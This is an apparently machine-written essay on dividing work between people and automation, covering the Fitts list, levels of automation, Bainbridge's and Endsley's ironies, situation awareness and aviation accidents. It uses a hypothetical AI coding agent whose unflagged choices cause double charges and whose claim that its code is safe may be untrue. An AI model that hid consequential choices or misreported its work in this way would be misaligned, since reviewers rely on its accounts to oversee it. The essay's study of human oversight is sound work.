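# Mixed-initiative interaction, situation awareness and the ironies of automation in dividing work between people and AI

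## How work is divided between people and automation

Mixed-initiative interaction, situation awareness and the ironies of automation all concern work that people and automated systems do together. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system may start an action, ask a question or hand over control. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is present in a situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the phrase for the ways automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

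Situation awareness and the ironies of automation are ideas from human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines. Much of its evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and laboratory simulations of them. The same problems now occur in office work, because companies hand whole tasks to AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person dictating each one. In all these settings, someone first decides which parts of the job go to people and which to machines, a decision human-factors researchers call function allocation.

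### Supervisory control

When a chemical reactor that has to stay at 180 °C is under manual control, an operator watches the temperature and adjusts a cooling valve by hand all shift. With an automatic controller, the operator types in 180 and the controller moves the valve. The operator still plans the day's production, enters the target values, watches the displays, works out the cause when a reading looks wrong, takes back control of the valve if necessary, and remembers what went wrong for next time. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines supervisory control as this work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control.

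One operator can supervise dozens of automated valves, which is a large part of their commercial appeal. But operators lose the information they got from turning a valve by hand. Someone who has turned one all morning knows when it has begun to stick.

The usual argument for keeping a human operator is that no designer can foresee every situation, and that people are more flexible and inventive than automation when something unforeseen happens. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) makes this argument for air traffic control. On this reasoning, the operator's job is to watch the machine and step in when it fails.

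Software engineering now has a case similar to the reactor. Suppose an engineer looks after an online shop's payments service, which charges customers' cards and issues refunds. The engineer used to write its code, but an AI coding agent now writes most of it. Given a request such as "if the bank doesn't answer, try the charge again", the agent reads the existing code, works out where the failures arise, chooses a remedy, edits the files, runs the tests and submits a proposed change. The engineer reads the change and either approves it, which puts it into the live service, or sends it back.

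Suppose the bank sometimes takes the money on the first attempt but its reply gets lost. A second attempt then charges the customer again, unless both attempts carry the same identifying key, which lets the bank recognise the repeat. The agent's code gives each attempt a new key, but the tests still pass because their simulated bank never loses a reply. Catching the flaw adds ten minutes to the engineer's review. If the engineer misses it, complaints start at two in the morning, and the engineer has to find the cause of the double charges in code that the agent wrote and the engineer has read only once.

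Like the person at the reactor, this engineer is an operator who sets a goal, checks on the work and intervenes. The reactor's operator watches a process that runs continuously, whereas the agent delivers its work in finished batches, so the engineer monitors it mostly by reviewing those batches.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. Fitts and nine co-authors wanted a general answer to how to divide responsibility between people and machines, and they set out eleven comparisons on one page. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all eleven.

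People had the advantage in six of the functions on the list: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. The machines of the day had the advantage in five: responding fast and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which included computation), and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list is a rule for assigning each function to whichever of the two performs it better.

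The rule suits the reactor. The controller should hold the temperature, since that task is repetitive and benefits from a fast, exact response, while the operator should judge whether an odd smell near a pump justifies a shutdown. The rule fits the payments service less clearly. The coding agent infers the cause of a fault from scattered symptoms, which is induction, and chooses a remedy, which takes judgement. Fitts and his co-authors assigned both abilities to people in 1951, but they limited their comparison to "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could name chess, face recognition and lip-reading as tasks computers did better than people under certain circumstances.

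The list has nonetheless stayed in use longer than the machines it described. According to a 1997 review of practice cited by de Winter and Dodou, the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) revisits the list with an experiment in which a person and a robot divide control of position and force in a shared physical task.

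### How automation changes the work that remains

Dekker and Woods (2002) made the best-known attack on the list in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title mocks the formula "men are better at, machines are better at". They criticise substitution, the assumption that a designer can replace a human part with a machine part without changing the rest of the job. They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A tally of who does what misses these effects. Dekker and Woods would instead ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

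*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) recounts a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who had new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors, assign the channels to a particular window and call that window up on the screen before each operation. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. No comparison of human and machine abilities would have assigned this task to either, because it did not exist until the equipment arrived.

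Reviewing an agent's code is a new task of the same sort. Looking for the flaw in a plausible finished change differs from writing the change, and the reviewer doesn't pick up what they would have learned by writing it, such as which parts of the service are fragile and why a strange-looking line has to stay.

The same authors describe a graver failure involving the Boeing 737 MAX. Software on the new aircraft could push its nose down. The manufacturer meant it to compensate for differences from earlier 737s and insisted that pilots moving to the new model should need no extra training, so officially their job had not changed. Neither the pilots nor the airlines knew that the software existed, and two aircraft crashed.

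Hollnagel and Dekker also object to the comparison itself. They argue that listing people and machines side by side describes people in engineering terms, which make them look slow, variable and unreliable. Yet that variability is what closes the gap between work as its designers imagined it and work as it is actually done. Nehemiah Jordan made a similar argument in 1963. If someone can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, they can build a machine to perform it, so the comparison will always end by removing the person. Fitts had accepted the premise in 1962, when he wrote that machines cannot match people at some tasks only because psychologists do not yet understand how people do them.

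De Winter and Dodou reply to Jordan that Fitts's list credits people with abilities, such as induction, that nobody could describe mechanically. That was a fair answer for 1951, when, by Fitts's account, no one had built a machine that reasoned inductively. It gets weaker as machines acquire more of these abilities.

Their main defence is better. They treat the list as a scientific theory of which functions end up with machines, and they find that it explains this well. Across aviation, robotics and driving, they find that routine work goes to the machine, while diagnosis, planning and improvisation stay with people. They add that the critics' talk of teamwork and complementarity is hard to test and gives no definite answer about whether to automate a given function. This seems right. Somebody at the online shop has to decide whether the agent may put its own changes live, and "make them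 get along" does not settle that. But a theory that predicts what companies will automate does not help determine whether the engineer will be able to trace the double charges at two in the morning, which is the other half of the problem.

De Winter and Dodou collect passages from 1951 in which Fitts and his co-authors urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one breaks down. They expected that a pilot who relied too heavily on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual flying, and they recommended active roles for air traffic controllers, because activity keeps people alert and in practice. Their eleven comparisons of people and machines included none of this, and later researchers cited the comparisons. Fitts came to regret them, writing in 1962 of "the trap of trying to make a list" and calling the effort "trivial and somewhat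 misleading".

### Levels and stages of automation

A list with two columns also suggests that a function belongs wholly to one side. The 1951 report already described intermediate arrangements, such as automatic control with a human monitor, and in 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up a much finer scale. They were working on undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. With one system from their laboratory, an operator could record a routine for removing a nut (grip, turn, pull, and turn again if the nut resists), leave the computer to run it, and grab the control stick at any moment to take over. The person and the computer could plainly share such a job in many ways. In its now usual wording the scale has ten levels:

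1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
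9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because an operator who does nothing, whether distracted, asleep or unsure, blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

The scale suits machines that choose or carry out actions, but it is poorly suited to those that only gather or interpret information. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) therefore distinguished three dimensions of automation: acquiring and integrating information, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the first dimension in two, giving four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These correspond roughly to how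 a person perceives, understands, decides and acts. Each stage can be automated to a different level. For example, a hospital can automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment entirely to the doctor, or do the reverse.

Three systems show how the scheme works: a bedside alarm that sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls below a limit, a tool that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and test results, and the coding agent. The numbers refer to the ten levels, which apply most naturally to choosing an action.

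| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert | High: measures constantly and calls attention to a low reading | Very low: compares one number with a limit | Level 1: the nurse decides | None |
| Diagnosis tool | Partial: uses what staff have entered | High: combines the findings into a ranked list of illnesses | Level 1: the doctor chooses the treatment | None |
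| Coding agent | High: searches the code and reads error records | High: infers the cause of the fault | Level 5: one proposed change, which goes live on approval | High: writes the code and runs the tests |

The first two rows are easy to fill in. If the diagnosis tool also recommended a drug, it would reach the third stage at level 4. The coding agent is harder to place because its level depends on what counts as a decision. The engineer approves the change as a whole, which is level 5. But the agent made dozens of smaller choices within that change, including the fresh key for each attempt, and acted on them without asking. The engineer can discover these choices by reading closely or asking the agent, so for them the arrangement is nearer to level 7 or 8. A company can therefore truthfully say that a person approves every change, even though nobody has considered the choice that causes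 the double charges. The agent's level can also rise without any improvement in its code. If the team starts letting changes go live after an hour without objections, the agent moves to level 6.

Researchers often combine stage and level into a single ordinal measure called the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind predict what real operators do.

Stages and levels describe a division of work at one moment, and the Fitts rule likewise compares the current abilities of person and machine. But the division of work changes the person's abilities. An engineer who wrote the payments service last year is a good judge of changes to it and quick in an emergency. After two years of only reviewing, the same engineer may be neither, and the comparison will then favour the agent more strongly than before, partly because of the earlier decision to use it. Leaving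 all the work to people would avoid this, but it would give up the speed and accuracy for which people build automation. How should tasks be divided if the division changes what the person can later do?

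## Bainbridge's ironies of automation, premise by premise

Bainbridge argued that the usual way of dividing work between people and automation defeats its own purpose. Her 1983 paper draws on other people's findings about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and reports no new experiment. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". The irony she described is that a company automates a plant because it considers its operators unreliable, then depends on them in the worst moments, when they are less prepared than they were before automation.

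### Why taking over gets harder

The main argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest.
2. The rest is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.
3. Taking over well requires practised skill and current knowledge of the process.
4. People get both from controlling the process themselves, and automation removes that work.
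5. Therefore automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone still controlling the process could do.

Designers who distrust operators make mistakes too, and Bainbridge noted that these mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job, so often nobody has thought about what a person would need to do them.

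Bainbridge illustrates practised skill with a change from one steady level to another. An experienced operator raising a reactor from 180 to 190 °C can predict what each action will do, so they make a few adjustments and the temperature moves smoothly to the new value. A novice has to wait and see what each action does, so they overshoot, correct too far and send the temperature swinging around the target. Because such skill fades without use, an expert who has only monitored for years may have become a novice again. After taking over, they can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than on an average day.

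Diagnosing a fault also takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have the chance to acquire.

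Bainbridge called the operator's knowledge of the current state of the process "working storage". It differs from the short-term memory that holds a telephone number because it consists of conclusions and plans instead of raw readings. For example, an operator might have worked out that the cooling water is warm today, so the next batch will need the valve opened early. Building this picture takes time, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Training can restore faded skills, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must still act on very little information about the plant's current state.

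Bainbridge's last irony, which follows from the same premises, is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators get plenty of practice at thinking about the process when alarms are frequent, but almost none when the system is very reliable. A company looking at its own record of smooth running would probably conclude that its operators need little training.

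### Checking a better decision-maker

Asking the operator only to watch, and to call a supervisor if anything looks wrong, does not escape the argument, because the supervisor's skills fade as well. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments as evidence that even motivated people cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Automation therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

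Bainbridge saw another, more serious problem with monitoring, which she called "an impossible task" for the operator. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster and takes more variables into account than a person can, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it would be good enough to evaluate them.

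This second argument would apply even to an operator whose skills were fresh, so more practice would not solve the problem. But the argument is slightly too strong, because an operator who could never calculate the best valve setting can still see that the reactor has reached 210 °C. The task is impossible only if the operator must remake a decision to check it, or if the bad result appears too late to correct.

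### The accident record

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, compared these claims with accidents. The closest match involved a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into its automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they silenced the alarms by raising the limit on how sharply it could turn, then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the second mate switched to manual steering and made them worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The mate had set the ship oscillating, as Bainbridge said an unpractised operator might, and did not know about the settings that had caused the trouble.

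In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms sounded almost immediately in a control room hundreds of miles away, but for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to a harmless gap in the flow. They restarted the pumps twice, pushing more oil out of the break. They also called in their supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Strauch adds other ironies, one of which is that automation can hide weak skills that a person had from the start. The captain of a turboprop that crashed at Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had twice failed a flight test before passing, but usually let the autopilot fly the approach, which in good weather left only the airspeed to manage. In cloud and snow, the captain let the airspeed fall until the aircraft stalled. Another irony is that publicizing these errors has not prevented them. Although airlines read accident reports closely, crews in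 accidents in 1984, 2009 and 2013 failed to monitor an airspeed they believed the automation was controlling. The airline in the 2013 crash had discouraged its pilots from even occasional manual flying, the practice Bainbridge recommended.

Strauch concludes that the ironies will probably persist, because no developer can promise a faultless system and the public will therefore want a person in charge. Strauch also concedes that accidents have become rarer. The United States had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, but as of 2017 its most recent fatal accident involving a passenger jet had happened in 2013.

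These cases show that the failures Bainbridge described do happen. They cannot show how often, because successful takeovers by pilots seldom lead to accident reports. The falling accident rate is compatible with her argument, since she described the problems automation leaves to the operator and did not claim that automated plants are more dangerous overall. But the falling rate does count against using her paper as a general case for keeping work manual.

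### Her remedies and when they work

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and how simple and cheap it is to shut the plant down. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down so that nobody has to take over. If the plant can safely keep running for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. She wrote that if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

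An aircraft in flight cannot stop when something fails. If the failure is fast but not instantaneous, operators can gain time with well-rehearsed responses that need little thought. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and designers who understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category of them.

Bainbridge suggested that operators maintain their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of the process, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should also cover general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures can't cover unforeseen faults either, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions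 and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

Operators also need to see that something is failing. Good automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a reactor's cooling system slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour, and the display stays at 180 °C until the valve is fully open. Strauch describes the same problem in a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine. The autopilot held the course by making larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should "fail obviously". Versions of the Fitts list counted degrading gracefully under strain as a human strength, but she thought designers should not copy this in computers, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

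Bainbridge's remaining remedy applies when a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions. The computer should then make those decisions by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when a faster or better method exists. This is her least commercially attractive remedy because it gives up some of the benefit of automating. Even with this remedy, checking takes effort. In a study she cited, people did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and had to check the computer as well.

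### Does the argument hold for reviewing code?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Bainbridge on keeping skills in practice, but cautions that her evidence is industrial and predates modern AI, so applying it to code review is an analogy. The online shop's engineer, who reviews an agent's changes to the payments service, shows where the analogy works.

Bainbridge's argument fits software engineering least well on time, because a proposed change can wait while the engineer studies it for ten minutes or a whole afternoon. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Unlike an operator's feel for a reactor, code is also written down, so an engineer who has lost track of it can read it again.

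Once the change is live, the payments service is a running process much like the reactor. If customers are being charged twice at two in the morning, the engineer has little time to rebuild that understanding. But the shop may be able to stop the double charges easily by switching off automatic second attempts at payment. Some payments would then fail, but the engineer could wait until morning to look for the cause. Software could even switch them off by itself whenever two charges for one order arrive close together. This would not return the money already taken, though, and neither would restoring yesterday's code, which would fully repair a bad page layout.

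The premise that people are left with only monitoring and takeover is also too strong for this work. According to research cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), experienced developers control coding agents by prompting them, approving their plans and validating their results. An engineer has to understand the problem to tell the agent that no order may be charged twice, even if the bank's reply gets lost, and giving that instruction exercises some of the knowledge needed for a takeover.

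The premise that automation removes the source of that knowledge holds up better. The same case study cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. They lost most of their advantage when they later had to extend the code without the agent.

Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible partly because a computer applies fully specified rules faster than anyone can check them. But a coding agent works from an incomplete request and guesses at what is missing, and the engineer may have information the agent lacks, such as that this bank sometimes loses its replies. The engineer can also simulate a lost reply and count the charges, which is far less work than writing the code again. An engineer can therefore check one change fairly easily, but may not be able to check a long queue of them.

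*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. It followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. So although a single change can wait, the growing queue put reviewers back under time pressure.

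Yet the share of changes that engineers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, which counts against the expectation that hurried review damages software at once. Perhaps the agents wrote good code, or the company's automated reviewers, which soon covered more changes than people did, caught the mistakes. Human review may also have caught few serious defects in the first place. But these figures mostly measure routine performance. They don't measure how well an engineer could trace a failure through code they had approved without comment, which is the kind of situation Bainbridge worried about.

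Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, accepts something close to her monitoring irony. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people cannot reliably find the subtle errors in plausible AI-written code, so their approval gives only an appearance of assurance. He proposes that other agents review routine changes, leaving people the risky ones and those the agents are uncertain about. This would shorten the queue of changes waiting for human review, but Monperrus presents no new experiment. He also acknowledges that an agent reviewing code from a similar model may miss the same errors, and proposes using several independent reviewers built on different models.

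The plan would also recreate the problem Bainbridge describes in the first half of her argument, because the engineer would see only the hardest changes to a service whose ordinary changes they no longer read. Bainbridge's remedy of regular hands-on control would then matter more, so the shop might have its engineers write part of the payments code themselves.

### Endsley's five ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended the list forty years after Bainbridge. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, holds that the old problems of lost skill, added complexity, mental workload and reduced awareness all carry over to AI. She then proposes five more ironies:

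1. AI is still not that intelligent.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people can understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent and obscure it is, the less people can tell what its limits and biases are and when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the less people can judge how far to trust it.

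The second irony is partly new. Complicated automation confused people long before machine learning, but engineers had written its rules and could look them up. A model trained on data has no list of rules, and its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to. An update can also change the model's behavior, so an engineer who has learned where the shop's agent tends to go wrong may find that this knowledge is out of date.

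The third irony is mostly an old one made worse, as Endsley acknowledges. People usually slow down and look for more information when they realise they have lost track of a situation, but they are poor at noticing that they have. She cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported becoming more complacent.

The new element in the fourth is bias that a system has picked up from its training data without its developers or users knowing. This undermines the idea of the operator as a separate check, because people tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence that agrees with it. The fifth has the least precedent in Bainbridge's control rooms. People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it, and a fluent answer can leave all of that out. For example, the coding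 agent's statement that its second attempts are safe reads equally well whether or not it is true.

Endsley's first irony has held up poorly. In 2023 she described ChatGPT as capable only of rephrasing information in its database and predicting the next words. Monperrus reports that coding systems went from resolving about 1.7% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test to more than 70% by late 2025. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, complain that human-factors science in general is lagging behind AI. But the other four ironies require only that AI sometimes makes errors and that someone expects a person to catch them. Endsley argues that these ironies grow more severe as AI improves. The main question is then whether serious errors become rare faster than people lose the ability to catch them, which her paper does not measure.

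Several of Endsley's remedies resemble Bainbridge's, including practice that preserves skills and enough time for a person to reorient before taking control. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, adds a safe fallback state, which is close to automatic shutdown. Endsley also wants developers to test the person and the AI together, and again whenever the AI changes. How many of these measures are worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she says that people can live with a bad film recommendation, and reserves her concern for high-risk industrial uses.

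### Are the remedies ironic too?

Hollnagel and Dekker apply the idea of irony to human factors itself. The field's standard remedies are training, procedures, design and automation, and they see all four as attempts to control variation in how people work, as if it were a defect. Procedures, for example, depend on their author having foreseen the situation. When the author did not, breaking the rule can be safer than following it. They argue that designers end up planning for an imaginary worker who obeys almost all the time and becomes creative exactly when the design fails.

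Bainbridge had already largely made this point in her remark about training people to follow instructions. Hollnagel and Dekker say that she did not explicitly address the substitution assumption that Dekker and Woods later criticised. But she rejected it in substance when she wrote that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

The strongest reply comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who responds to earlier books in which Hollnagel makes the same general case. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) denies that engineers see people mainly as a liability. She argues that airlines want fewer pilots in the cockpit because pilots are expensive and scarce, and that the US regulator resists for safety reasons. Variation becomes a safety problem only when it crosses a safe boundary, and people often discover where the boundary is by crossing it. She therefore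 thinks people learn little about safety from smooth operation. Operators used the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose.

Human-factors researchers had also rejected the attitude that Hollnagel and Dekker attribute to them. In *The science of human factors*, Russ, Fairbanks and colleagues (2013) say that the field aims to design systems that can withstand unexpected events, that trying to eliminate human error is futile, and that training is generally a weak way to improve safety. But they were writing to correct medical papers and hospitals that blamed staff or retrained them in the name of human factors. The criticism therefore seems a much fairer description of what many organisations do than of the research.

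Bainbridge's account of skill gives a reason Leveson could accept for allowing some variation in how operators work. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying different ways of controlling it, and they draw on that knowledge when something unfamiliar happens. Managers can allow this within safe limits on ordinary days and have operators practise the dangerous cases on a simulator.

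## Situation awareness and how automation reduces it

Bainbridge's "working storage", an operator's picture of what the process is currently doing, is close to what later researchers call situation awareness. Endsley formally defined the term in 1988, and her 1995 model of it remains the most widely cited. The model has three levels: perception of the relevant facts, comprehension of what they mean for the person's goals, and projection of what is likely to happen next.

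The engineer reviewing the coding agent's change to the payments service needs all three. Perception means noticing that the code gives each payment attempt a new key. Comprehension means realising that the bank will therefore treat a second attempt as a new purchase. Projection means foreseeing that a customer will pay twice the next time the bank's reply gets lost. An engineer who reads every line may notice the new key without considering its effect, and approve the change.

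The levels apply again at two in the morning, once the change is live. The engineer sees pairs of identical charges, works out that they come from automatic retries rather than customers clicking twice, and predicts many more when the morning's orders start. People don't always follow this order. In Endsley's model, expectations also direct attention, so an engineer who already suspects lost replies will look at the keys first.

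### What people confuse it with

A mental model is lasting knowledge of how something works, such as knowing that the bank uses keys to recognise repeats, while situation awareness is knowledge of its current state. The engineer needs the mental model to make sense of the code, but could have a good one and still not know that yesterday's change broke the rule. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, relates the distinction between working and long-term memory to how fast things change. A pilot's awareness of the flight is out of date in seconds, whereas an engineer's awareness of a service might once have stayed accurate for weeks, but it won't if an agent changes the code every day.

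Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. It helps with perception, but a vigilant engineer can look at the faulty line without understanding it. Skill is also different from awareness, since a pilot may know that the aircraft is losing lift and still handle the controls badly. Wickens also separates awareness from decisions. An engineer who foresees the double charges might still approve the change because the shop's sale starts at noon.

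Situation awareness includes awareness of the automation itself, such as knowing which mode it is in. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible mode error. The crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The engineer faces a similar risk if the agent can connect to either the bank's test system or the live one, because a command that is harmless on the test system would charge real cards on the live one.

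Adams and Pew argued in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990) that maintaining situation awareness takes active attention and inference, so any estimate of the crew's workload should include it. A company that counts only the typing an agent saves will therefore overestimate how much time its engineers gain.

### Measuring awareness with SAGAT

Since people often fail to notice that they have lost track, asking them how aware they feel is a poor test. Endsley's alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which works like this:

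1. Researchers list what someone doing the job needs to know and turn the list into questions about all three levels.
2. The person does the job in a simulator, which the researchers freeze at a random moment.
3. The researchers blank the displays.
4. The person quickly answers a selection of the questions from memory.
5. The researchers score the answers against the simulator's record of the true state, then restart the run.

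Researchers might freeze a simulated outage and ask the payments engineer how many orders have been charged twice, which part of the service is causing it, and whether the number will rise in the next ten minutes. They can check each answer against the simulator, so the score does not depend on whether the engineer goes on to fix the problem.

SAGAT's main weakness is that it tests memory. A good operator may not bother to remember a number that is always on the screen, and would lose marks for it once the screen goes blank. Another method leaves the displays on and times how long people take to find each answer, which gives them credit for knowing where to look. SAGAT's questions can also teach people what to pay attention to for the rest of the run. In Endsley's own tests in 1995, the freezes did not harm performance, but that does not rule out such learning.

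The method also needs a simulator, so researchers cannot use it during a real flight or a live outage. They also choose the questions, and if they do not think to ask about lost replies, an engineer can score full marks while knowing nothing about the fault that matters.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

When automation fails, people who have been supervising it often take over more slowly or less well than people who were doing the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris attributed it to a possible loss of skill and of situation awareness. They suggested three ways automation could lower awareness. People may watch less carefully because their vigilance fades or they become complacent, they may take in information passively instead of working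 with it actively, or the automation may change the feedback they receive.

Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task in which participants chose routes for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules modelled on human expertise. They compared five arrangements: participants decided alone, the system offered advice, the system acted with the participant's consent, the system acted unless the participant vetoed it, or the system did everything. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to choose routes themselves.

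Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Full automation reduced awareness the most, and keeping some control over the decisions protected it. People who had worked with the automation perceived the facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant.

This pattern led Endsley and Kiris to favour passive processing as the explanation. If participants had stopped watching, they should have missed the facts too. Someone choosing a route has to compare the options and work out why one is better, whereas someone reading a recommendation can take in the same facts without connecting them. The experiment also separates lost awareness from lost skill better than most accidents do, because its participants had no skill built up over years to lose. But it measured only a delay in simple decisions, so it does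 not show that passive supervisors make disastrous ones.

Later experiments show that automation does not lower awareness in every case. Endsley and David Kaber tested thirty people at several levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, probably because this left people with more attention for the situation. People recovered from failures less well when the computer carried out the option. Across many pooled experiments, however, awareness tends to fall as the degree of automation rises.

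People can also perform better while being less aware of the situation. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a study by Marquez and Cummings in which participants performed better with an automatically proposed path than with one they had planned, but had significantly lower awareness. *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* describes a submarine simulation by Chen and colleagues in which lines drawn on the sonar display helped people judge how close other vessels would come, but lowered their scores on a standard awareness measure. Some of the benefits depended on whether the same people tried both versions of the display.

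There are other possible explanations besides passive processing. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, link the out-of-the-loop problem to the mind's tendency to drift to unrelated matters. Mind wandering should impair perception as well as comprehension, so it does not explain the navigation experiment well. It is more plausible on a night flight, where a crew may have nothing to do for hours. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* discusses another possible cause, that operators lose the feeling of controlling events. Researchers are also trying to tell such causes apart while people work. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) looks for eye movements that distinguish disengagement from reduced vigilance.

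If passive processing reduces awareness in code review, an engineer who approves the agent's change may remember a week later that the service retries requests, but not what happens if a reply is lost. Asking engineers to read more carefully would do little to prevent this, but it might help more to have them write down what should happen after a lost reply before they open the agent's code.

### Air France 447

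On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot, at night, at about 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened next from the flight recorders.

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally prevent an A330 from stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot at the controls raised it, sharply at first and then persistently. Within a minute the aircraft had climbed too high to sustain flight. It stalled and fell into the sea four minutes and 23 seconds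 after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

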